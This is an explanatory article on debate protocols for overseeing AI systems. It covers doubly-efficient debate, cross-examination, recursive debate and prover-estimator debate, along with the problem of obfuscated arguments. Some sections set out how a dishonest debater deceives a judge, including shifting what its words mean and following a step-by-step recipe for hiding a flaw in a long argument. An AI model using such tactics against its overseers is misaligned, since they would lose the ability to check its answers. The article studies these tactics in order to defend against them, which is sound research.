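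The circuit debate is easier to follow because Bob's pointer works like a page reference. Irving and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice says the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. She can't switch to another lemma later, because she has called this one the first mistake. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The debate then has to continue until the disputed step is simple enough to check.

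Most of the judge's queries only locate that step, and counting bits leaves out the time it takes to understand it.

Reading so little also makes the judge more dependent on Bob. As in the prime debate, Alice wins if Bob disputes the wrong step, but a judge who read her whole list might have noticed the error without him.

The method also needs a circuit for the judge, and nobody has a circuit for a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the query count when debaters can't see how the judge works, when they have limited computing power, or when the debate requires human judgement. They also ask whether the query count would still grow logarithmically in debates between real language models.

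## What if human judgement is a black box and the debaters have limits too?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It treats human judgement as an oracle, so it doesn't need a circuit for the judge. It limits the honest debater to a realistic amount of computing power but still lets the dishonest debater compute without limit.

Their main example is a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be right, and they mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Only human judgement can settle what "right" means, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would cost far too much.

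Both the debaters and the judge can query the oracle, but only the judge's queries take up human time, because a real person answers them. When a debater queries the oracle, the AI system predicts what a person would answer, based on its training. After training, the debate runs without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Why one AI system may not be enough

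For problems with a precise mathematical definition, a judge who can make random choices needs only one debater. Shamir proved this in 1992, and theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". The PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs, shows how to encode the solution to any NP problem so that a judge can usefully check it by reading three randomly chosen bits.

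The proofs of both theorems turn a computation into algebra, which requires knowing how each step works. Steps that consult a black box can't be converted this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false for computations that include such steps. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods to human judgement, because they would have to "read the code" behind it.

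Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and a single AI system claims that a lawyer would approve all of them, but the lawyer would reject one. If the judge asks the lawyer about 100 clauses chosen at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1%. Questioning the system more cleverly doesn't help, because the judge may learn nothing about the other clauses from the lawyer's opinion of one. A second debater, Bob, can point to the bad clause, and then the judge needs to ask the lawyer only about that one.

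The 2018 halving debate still works with a black box because it doesn't require anyone to look inside a step. If the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks it. Complexity theorists say a result like this "relativises", meaning it remains true when everyone can consult the same oracle.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) looks for cases where a single system is enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can work for every computation with an oracle. Their methods therefore cover special cases, such as robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

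In one of these methods, the system first commits to a full list of questions and predicted human answers. A cryptographic fingerprint prevents it from changing the list later. The system then proves that the list leads to the claimed result, and the judge asks people a random sample of the questions. If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, a sample of 300 exposes it about 95% of the time. This method is secure only against systems that can't break the cryptography.

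Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural for human judgement, since a result that depends on a few fallible answers doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This would reduce the risk of misjudging a clause, but it wouldn't make the contract example robust, because one bad clause in 10,000 would still change the correct answer.

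They also give a method that requires only one query from the judge when the oracle has a simple algebraic form, as a suitably encoded database does. Nobody knows of such a form for a lawyer's opinions.

### Alice's transcript and Bob's challenge

Doubly-efficient debate begins with a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps are mechanical, and others ask for a human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 work, describes the basic protocol as follows:

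1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step, including her predictions of the human answers. This is her transcript.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and checks it, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct.

As in the circuit debate, a false final answer means at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. If the other debater's transcript is correct, she wins whichever step Bob names.

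Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by three parameters:

- the running time of the honest debaters
- the running time of the judge
- the number of questions that the judge puts to the oracle.

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The judge's time should grow at most in proportion to the length of the input and of a single oracle question. The number of questions should grow more slowly than the input, and ideally not at all. Completeness and soundness must hold even if the opponent has unlimited time.

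The theorem for this protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Let *l* be the length of an oracle question in bits. Then, up to constant factors, the honest debaters need time T log T and the judge needs time *l* log T. The number of human answers is constant, and in the protocol above it is at most one.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a large set of supplier contracts complies with its rules. The review takes about a million steps. In 100,000 of them, a lawyer has to decide whether a clause is acceptable. The rest are mechanical, such as looking up definitions and adding up liabilities. Each question to the lawyer is up to 10,000 bits long, or about 1,250 characters.

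| Participant | What they do | How much work it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Carries out the review and predicts the lawyer's opinions | A million steps, including 100,000 predictions |
| Bob | Repeats the review and names a step he disputes | A million steps, then a 20-bit step number |
| Judge | Looks up the disputed step and the text it depends on | Up to 10,000 bits of text, each with a 20-bit location |
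| Lawyer | Gives an opinion if the disputed step calls for one | One question at most |

If each opinion takes five minutes, the lawyer would need more than 8,000 hours to do the review without debate, or about four years of full-time work. With debate, the lawyer would need five minutes, and software would handle the judge's look-ups, which total around 200,000 bits.

Extra computing power doesn't help Alice in this debate. However long she spends designing a false transcript, Bob can expose it with roughly the work of doing the review once. This makes precise the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In training, the honest side can therefore always expect a higher reward, even when its opponent has far more computing power.

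### When people give different answers

Different people may answer the same question differently, and one person may answer it differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to an oracle that answers each question "yes" with a fixed probability. Alice's transcript now contains random outcomes, as it did in the flood simulation. There, she could choose a century without floods, and each year still looked plausible.

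In the new protocol, neither debater can choose the outcomes. They settle each step like this:

1. Alice states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The result is "yes" if this total is no higher than Alice's probability.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares their answers with her figure.

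If Bob never stops the debate, the last result is the verdict. One honest debater is enough to keep the draws fair, because the sum of a truly random number and any independently chosen number is still random. In the flood simulation, Alice has to state the true chance of a flood each year, so she can no longer choose a century without floods.

Alice could still make each probability slightly wrong. Suppose the instructions are to answer "yes" if any of a million questions gets a "yes", and nobody would ever say "yes" to any of them. If Alice gives each question a one-in-a-million chance of "yes", the final answer will be "yes" 63% of the time, even though her error on each question is far too small for the judge to detect.

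For this reason, the theorem applies only to K-Lipschitz instructions. An instruction is K-Lipschitz if, when the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. In the example above, K would have to be about a million.

K can also be small when there are many questions. Suppose the final answer is the majority answer to a million questions, and each has a 90% chance of being answered "yes". The result would change only if those probabilities fell by about 40 percentage points, so K is about 2.5.

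According to the theorem, the number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate widens this gap.

The constant in the theorem is so large that even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to check a single step. In the contract review, that is 200 times as many answers as the judge would get by asking the lawyer about every clause once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean, a program for checking proofs, using a slightly different protocol with other constants.

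Much of the work comes from how precise the check must be, as the paper's example of a literature review shows. A researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and says to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find such a flaw in it. Bob disagrees and stops the debate.

If K is 1, Alice wins only if the measured share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 260,000 respondents to be that precise. So the theorem shows that the number of human judgements needed stops growing as the task gets longer, but that number is still far too high for this version to be practical.

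### When Alice has to find the solution

So far, Alice has followed instructions that someone else wrote. The researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and leave Alice to write the plan, justify it and carry it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the plan and its justification a witness, the general term for a proposed solution that someone can check. The route in the delivery problem is also a witness.

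Alice states the witness first, and the debate is then about the steps needed to check it. Theorem 7.1 in their paper covers oracles with fixed answers, and Theorem 7.2 covers random answers when the checking procedure is K-Lipschitz. The costs are almost the same as before:

| Setting | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions given, fixed answers | T log T | *l* log T | Constant |
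| Instructions given, random answers | K²T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |
| Witness needed, fixed answers (7.1) | T | *l* log T | Constant |
| Witness needed, random answers (7.2) | K²T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |

All the entries leave out constant factors, including the very large one for random answers. The last two rows also leave out the time to find the witness. Finding it may be the hardest part of the task, but only Alice has to do it, because Bob can read her witness and look for a fault.

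If no witness would pass the check, Bob can beat whatever Alice proposes. Alice also loses if a good witness exists but she fails to find it. Her defeat therefore shows only that the witness she proposed failed, and a better one might still exist.

### Cross-examination

The fresh copies in the random protocol are an example of cross-examination. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced the idea in *Writeup* (2020), a progress report on their work at OpenAI, after running debates between people about physics problems. They found that dishonest debaters often escaped criticism by changing what their words meant.

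One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean two things here:

- If it means only the ice, the ice does displace more water, but this doesn't show that the tub overflows.
- If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase.

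The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the latest objection. Explaining the switch to the judge took a lot of space, and each argument was limited to 250 characters.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can take a copy of the opponent from just after it made the claim and ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids it. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack, and if its answers vary, they can quote one that contradicts what the opponent said later.

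Under the rules Barnes and colleagues propose, a debater can ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange the debater quotes.

One can easily copy a language model by running it again without the later messages. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers from the other's notes, but had not tested this.

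In doubly-efficient debate, cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse the halving debate, in which the judge checks every midpoint that Alice states. If the contract review uses 10 million bits of memory, 20 midpoints total 200 million bits.

With cross-examination, Alice's whole transcript is fixed before Bob names a step, and the judge looks up only the roughly 200,000 bits that step depends on. Cross-examination reduces how much the judge reads but not how much human judgement is needed, since the lawyer answers at most one question with or without it.

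Cross-examination also gives each debater an incentive to keep its answers consistent with those of its own copies but unpredictable to the opponent, which may be another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't agree on one in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

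Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, has neither cross-examination nor counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists restoring both without losing the protocol's advantages as an open research problem.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Some arguments are too big for Alice to write out as a transcript. Suppose a claim rests on 99 papers, each paper on 99 findings, and each finding on 99 measurements. Two AI systems might manage to check all 970,299 measurements. With ten levels instead of three, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁹ measurements, which is too many to write out.

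In 2026, Li and colleagues published a recursive debate for arguments like this. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of the papers support it". Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
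3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.

At the bottom, the judge puts the leaf question to the human-judgement oracle, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure in the second step is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If reversing a set of Alice's answers would change the conclusion, the weights of the corresponding subclaims must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

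Suppose the claim needs the support of most of the 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If he picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false answer is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

| Rule for the conclusion | Papers that Alice says support it | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking an error |
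|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Most of 99 papers | 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 papers | 99 | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

With a limit of 4, only the first argument is allowed. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, so he can challenge an argument without knowing whether any of them is sound, even when finding the exact flaw would be too hard for him.

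The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice always wins if she can split the claim within the sensitivity limit ρ at every level and answer the subclaims correctly. It also guarantees that if her original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ whatever strategy she uses, where *d* is the number of levels.

With three levels and a limit of 4, one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Since an honest Alice never loses, a single loss is enough to reject her claim, and 293 runs catch a false claim with 99% probability. This takes 293 leaf questions instead of 970,299. Deep arguments would still take many runs, about 4.8 million for ten levels.

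Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems but has weaker guarantees. Its protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, so it can still fail on a few. Bob's winning strategy also depends on what Alice does, possibly in a complicated way. The new protocol's guarantees hold for each question, and honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

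They also prove that no protocol can do much better without more information about human judgement. If every split has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are three levels of different questions, a judge who wants to be right 99% of the time must query the oracle at least 63 times. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree of arguments. They call the protocol "instance optimal" because the limit applies to each argument, not just the hardest ones.

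The restriction on sensitivity excludes many ordinary claims. Li and colleagues consider it natural because, they argue, people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. But the claim that every clause in a 1,000-clause contract is acceptable has a sensitivity of 1,000 and may still be sound. Alice's transcript would suit this claim better, because she and Bob can both go through 1,000 clauses.

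### When the human version is too long

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the honest debater has a computation that is short enough to carry out and that people can judge step by step. The debater might have a correct answer without having such a computation. For example, an AI system might recognise from experience that a contract will lead to a dispute, but be unable to show this in steps a lawyer could check.

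*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether such steps must always exist. Human judgement is a computation, so a widely held conjecture implies that a version people can judge should be only polynomially longer than the AI system's own computation. But this could still be far too long. If the system takes 10,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, the transcript has a trillion steps, and Alice would need about 32 years to write it at a thousand steps a second.

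The debaters also have to predict human judgement extremely well. If Alice correctly predicts 99.99% of the lawyer's 100,000 opinions in the contract review, she still gets about 10 wrong. Bob needs only one of these mistakes to beat her, even if her final answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough. Their guarantees also assume that the human answers are right often enough for the instructions to reach the correct result, and a systematic error can break this assumption.

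Alice can shorten the transcript by writing down the AI system's own steps instead of the full human version, and expanding only the step that Bob disputes into smaller ones that people can judge. But some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can check, and she can make an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither knows where.

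## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

Irving and others had warned for several years that some debates would be too hard for the debaters to play well. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people run into this problem in practice. In debates about physics, a dishonest debater could often give an obfuscated argument whose fatal error neither side could find, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix.

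### Debates between people

The judges were online workers who knew less physics than the debaters. Many of the first judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. A judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard.

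The debates were recursive. In each round, both debaters answered a question and supported their answers with subquestions. The debate then moved to one disputed subquestion, and so on until the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano added rules as they discovered new ways to cheat:

- A dishonest debater could return to the same question again and again, so the debate never reached an end. Under the new rules, choosing where the debate went next cost a small part of a debater's score.
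- An argument could consist of true statements and still suggest a false conclusion. The new rules let the honest debater dispute whether the statements supported the answer.
- A debater who claimed to be 99.99% sure could beat an honest opponent who said 98%, because the claim would turn out to be true 98% of the time. The new scoring rewarded accurate probabilities instead of wins.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, and neither did cross-examination. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg problem and questions about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The recipe is roughly this:

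1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Check that the subclaim would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Defend the subclaim in the same way.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer easily. In the physics examples, nobody could tell at the early branches which half of the argument contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake except by checking every statement.

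They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure how much the tactic helped in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater could simply be vague or change the subject.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can hide a flaw from everyone, including themselves. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement that nobody can check, such as "this digit of pi is even", for a digit far beyond any that people have computed. She then makes two claims:

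- The digit is even.
- If the digit is even, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims must be false. It's the first if the digit is odd and the second if it's even. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which.

She can split each claim again with another unknown statement, so that exactly one of four claims is false, then one of eight. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge would be suspicious of an argument about iceberg physics that relied on digits of pi, but the physics debaters used subclaims that sounded relevant.

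Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, so the expected number of flaws is one. Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he can only guess where the flaw is. If there is exactly one, his chance of hitting it is 1 in 1,000. The judge checks the step he names and almost always finds it correct, so Alice wins. Bob would need the judge to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of exposing her.

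Now suppose Alice has an honest argument with 1,000 steps, all of them correct. A dishonest Bob says an argument this long is bound to contain a mistake, although he can't say where. The judge checks one step and finds it correct. The judge would almost certainly have seen the same result in the dishonest case.

Asking the judge how confident they are in each step doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of each step, and few people can tell 99.9% confidence from 99.99%.

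The physics debates had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 statements. The largest disagreement about any final statement was between 96% and almost 100%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

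### Hiding the flaw behind a factoring problem

Computers can quickly find out that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If p is prime, then p divides 2ᵖ − 2. Dividing 2¹⁵ − 2, or 32,766, by 15 leaves a remainder of 6, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, which computers use for large numbers, improves on this idea.

Finding the factors of a large number can be much harder than multiplying them. Nobody has published an efficient method for recovering two large secret primes from their product, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Barnes and Christiano use it to build an obfuscated argument with the 617-digit number RSA-2048.

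Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows she is wrong, but he has to choose an interval to dispute. Whichever he picks, Alice divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.

If Bob could always choose an interval that contains a factor, his choices would lead him to the factor. Choosing between two intervals each time, he would need about 2,048 choices. Finding the false subclaim is therefore as hard as factoring the number. Alice needs hardly any computing power to put him in this position.

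*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the same example to show how recursive debate can lose its efficiency. In a debate with two levels, Alice might write 1,000 steps and then expand the one Bob disputes into 1,000 smaller steps. The debaters work through 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if Bob doesn't know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the debaters have to expand them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

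One possible remedy is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. If she wrongly says no, he can show her the factor. This works only if Alice cannot tell his test from a genuine question and Bob can invent a similar question whose answer he knows.

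For some problems, such as the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, Bob can't do this because producing a solved example is as hard as solving a puzzle. Alice could also reply that she doesn't know, and the researchers had no formal rule for when that should count against her.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than searching for factors. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it is correct, whereas failing to find a factor means very little.

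In physics, the honest debater may have no such explanation. An expert who has solved many similar problems might feel that one approach is clean and another is messy. That feeling may be a good reason to distrust the messy argument, but it is hard to justify to a judge who lacks the experience.

### Why the judge can't reject every long argument

A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. This would protect soundness but reduce completeness, because the judge would also reject some true claims. For example, an honest 1,000-step argument would lose even though every step was correct.

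Honest debaters can't always avoid long arguments, because knowledge that comes from experience may take many small steps to justify to a layperson. An expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in those steps, because the steps differ from the reasoning that led to the original belief.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI debaters could use their knowledge to explore enormous arguments and show the judge only the important parts. After the experiments, they called this hope overly optimistic. They argued that if the debaters have polynomial computing time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, a large step down from PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins.

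They thought one could still trust an argument if it was small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to fail only if it contained many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on writing the argument out in full, while prover-estimator debate relies on robustness.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to find a place where his probabilities are wrong.

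The debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw selects one combination, using Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule determines whether the claim would be true in that case. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
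5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the leaf question, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The rounds count down from *d* to 0, with the leaf question in round 0. Let *p* be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let *v* be 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. Let *a* be 1 if Alice says *p* is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she says it is about right. In round *k*, Alice receives

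*rᵏ* × *a* × (*v* − *p*),

and Bob loses the same amount. The number *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate approaches the leaf question. Before the first round, Alice also has a chance to win a starting reward of *rᵈ⁺¹*. She gets it if a random draw using Bob's first probability agrees with her opening answer.

Take the claim that most of 12 studies support a drug, when 8 of them really do. The judge can check any one study, and *r* is 1/4. If Alice honestly says the claim is true, her average reward depends on Bob as follows:

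| What Bob does | Starting reward | Points for the main claim | Points at the leaf question | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct probabilities throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Denies the claim, then gives correct answers about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Denies the claim, then says that two of the supporting studies are wrong but he doesn't know which | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

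In the last row, Bob's answers imply that only 6 of the 12 studies support the drug, which fits his denial of the claim. But he has to give each of the eight studies that do support it only a 75% chance of doing so. Alice picks one of them and says that 75% is too low. The judge confirms that the study supports the drug, and Alice gains 1 − 0.75, or 1/4. Bob does best by telling the truth from the start, since this limits Alice's gain to 1/16.

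The protocol treats an obfuscated argument differently. For example, Alice might defend a false claim with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim is certainly false, so Alice gets no starting reward. He then says exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be wrong. Whichever step is randomly drawn as the wrong one, the claim is false, which agrees with his first answer.

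Alice now has to choose a step, and Bob has said that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says 99.9% is too high, so she can't profit from a flaw she can't find.

This works because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he could only give each step a separate 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument would come out correct in 37% of draws. That would contradict his statement that the claim is false, and Alice could win points for the contradiction.

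### Which arguments are stable?

An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if small errors in Bob's probabilities can't change the conclusion much. Otherwise, Bob could deny a true claim and spread the error so thinly over the subclaims that she would gain almost nothing from any of them.

The formal condition is called *ρ*-stability. Let *z* be the correct answers to a set of subclaims. Consider any random set of answers *z′* in which each answer has a probability of at most *ε* of differing from the correct one. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every such *z′* and every *ε* greater than 0,

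P(the conclusion from *z′* differs from the conclusion from *z*) ≤ *ρε*.

This has to hold at every split the debate might reach when Alice uses her strategy. The protocol sets *r* to 1/*ρ*, so the stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* in each round. If Bob makes his error *ρ* times smaller by spreading it over the subclaims, the higher stakes cancel the benefit.

The 12 studies meet the condition with *ρ* = 4. The most efficient way to overturn the conclusion is to reverse two of the eight supporting studies at random. Each supporting study then has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, and the conclusion always changes, so the probability of a change is 1 = 4 × 1/4, exactly the limit.

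An argument whose 1,000 steps must all be correct does not meet the condition with *ρ* = 4. The smallest *ρ* that meets it is the sensitivity that Li and colleagues calculate, which is 1,000 for this argument, as it is for the claim about the 1,000-clause contract.

Alice can't avoid this by repeatedly halving the argument. Each split would need only *ρ* = 2, but she would need ten levels to reach single steps. Her guaranteed reward would be 1 in 2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, so training would get little more signal than from random guesses at the flawed step.

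The 2025 version of the prover-estimator theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a revised version in July 2026 corrected the error.

An argument can become more stable if several independent pieces of evidence support each of its claims. Alice can then make each claim depend on a majority of the evidence. In code review, for instance, she might supply many tests so the case for her program doesn't depend on any single one.

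The protocol doesn't check whether evidence is independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty data may look like ten separate pieces of evidence, yet all be wrong for the same reason. In the basic protocol, an honest Alice loses her guaranteed reward if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, if someone uses majority votes to make arguments stable, protection against false claims also depends on the evidence being independent.

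### How much work does Bob have to do?

The theorem gives a guarantee for each side. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and all her splits are *ρ*-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρᵈ⁺¹* on each question, however much computing power Bob has.

For the second guarantee, Alice may use any strategy, including unstable arguments with subclaims that neither debater can solve. Bob then has a strategy that limits her average reward to

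P(her opening answer is correct) / *ρᵈ⁺¹* + *η*,

where *η* is a margin of error that the designers can choose. If there are *q* subclaims in each split and the question is *n* bits long, Bob's strategy needs a circuit of size

O(*q* × 2³*ᵠ* × *n* × *d*² / *η*²).

Each gate in this circuit may consult Alice's strategy, so Bob's work is a limited multiple of hers and doesn't grow with the difficulty of the subclaims. For example, he no longer has to factor RSA-2048 to beat her.

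Together, the guarantees give Alice a reason to answer correctly. If the subclaims are almost always stable and answerable, training should settle where she correctly answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions, where *ε* is a chosen error level. This assumes that training finds a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

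Stable arguments also need fewer training debates. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, Bob would expose a single hidden flaw once in 100,000 debates if he guessed at random. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs more than half of them, *ρ* is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal is then proportional to 2⁵, or 32.

The circuit bound is less encouraging for arguments of ordinary size. The factor *q* × 2³*ᵠ* is 1,536 for three subclaims but about 800 billion for the 12 studies, so Alice would have to divide the evidence into small groups.

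The depth of the argument matters too, because *η* has to be smaller than the honest reward. If each claim splits into three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it, *ρ* is 1.5. With ten levels and an *ε* of 1%, the formula gives about 10¹³ gates, even without *n* and the constant factor hidden by the O. The whole argument has only 59,049 leaf questions, so Bob might as well read them all. The advantage appears only in far larger arguments, although Bob may sometimes need less work than the bound allows.

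The theorem proves that a suitable strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers, then repeatedly adjusts them to remove any pattern that would let Alice tell them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such pattern remains. But each adjustment requires the correct answers, which may take exponential computing power to obtain. In practice, Bob would have to learn his strategy through training.

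Alice and Bob also need similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same methods for solving problems. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes commented there that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her opinion, the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020.

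Barnes said she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because the difficulty is in accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the stability condition then excludes many honest arguments too. Her example was a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the revised definition, such a proof can be *ρ*-stable, but if the proof is long, the honest debater's reward becomes tiny.

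Irving agreed with her first comment. He said the UK AI Security Institute hoped to support more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. In his post with Brown-Cohen, he had also acknowledged that the protocol "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

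In a later comment, Irving emphasised that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, a mathematical trick could make almost any problem look stable by rewriting it with many redundant pieces of evidence that she couldn't evaluate.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim.

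On the other hand, she thought it was easy to find things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them. Her example was a model that learns to translate without any translated examples. It might know what a sentence means from patterns in a huge amount of text, but have no compact way to prove the translation to a judge.

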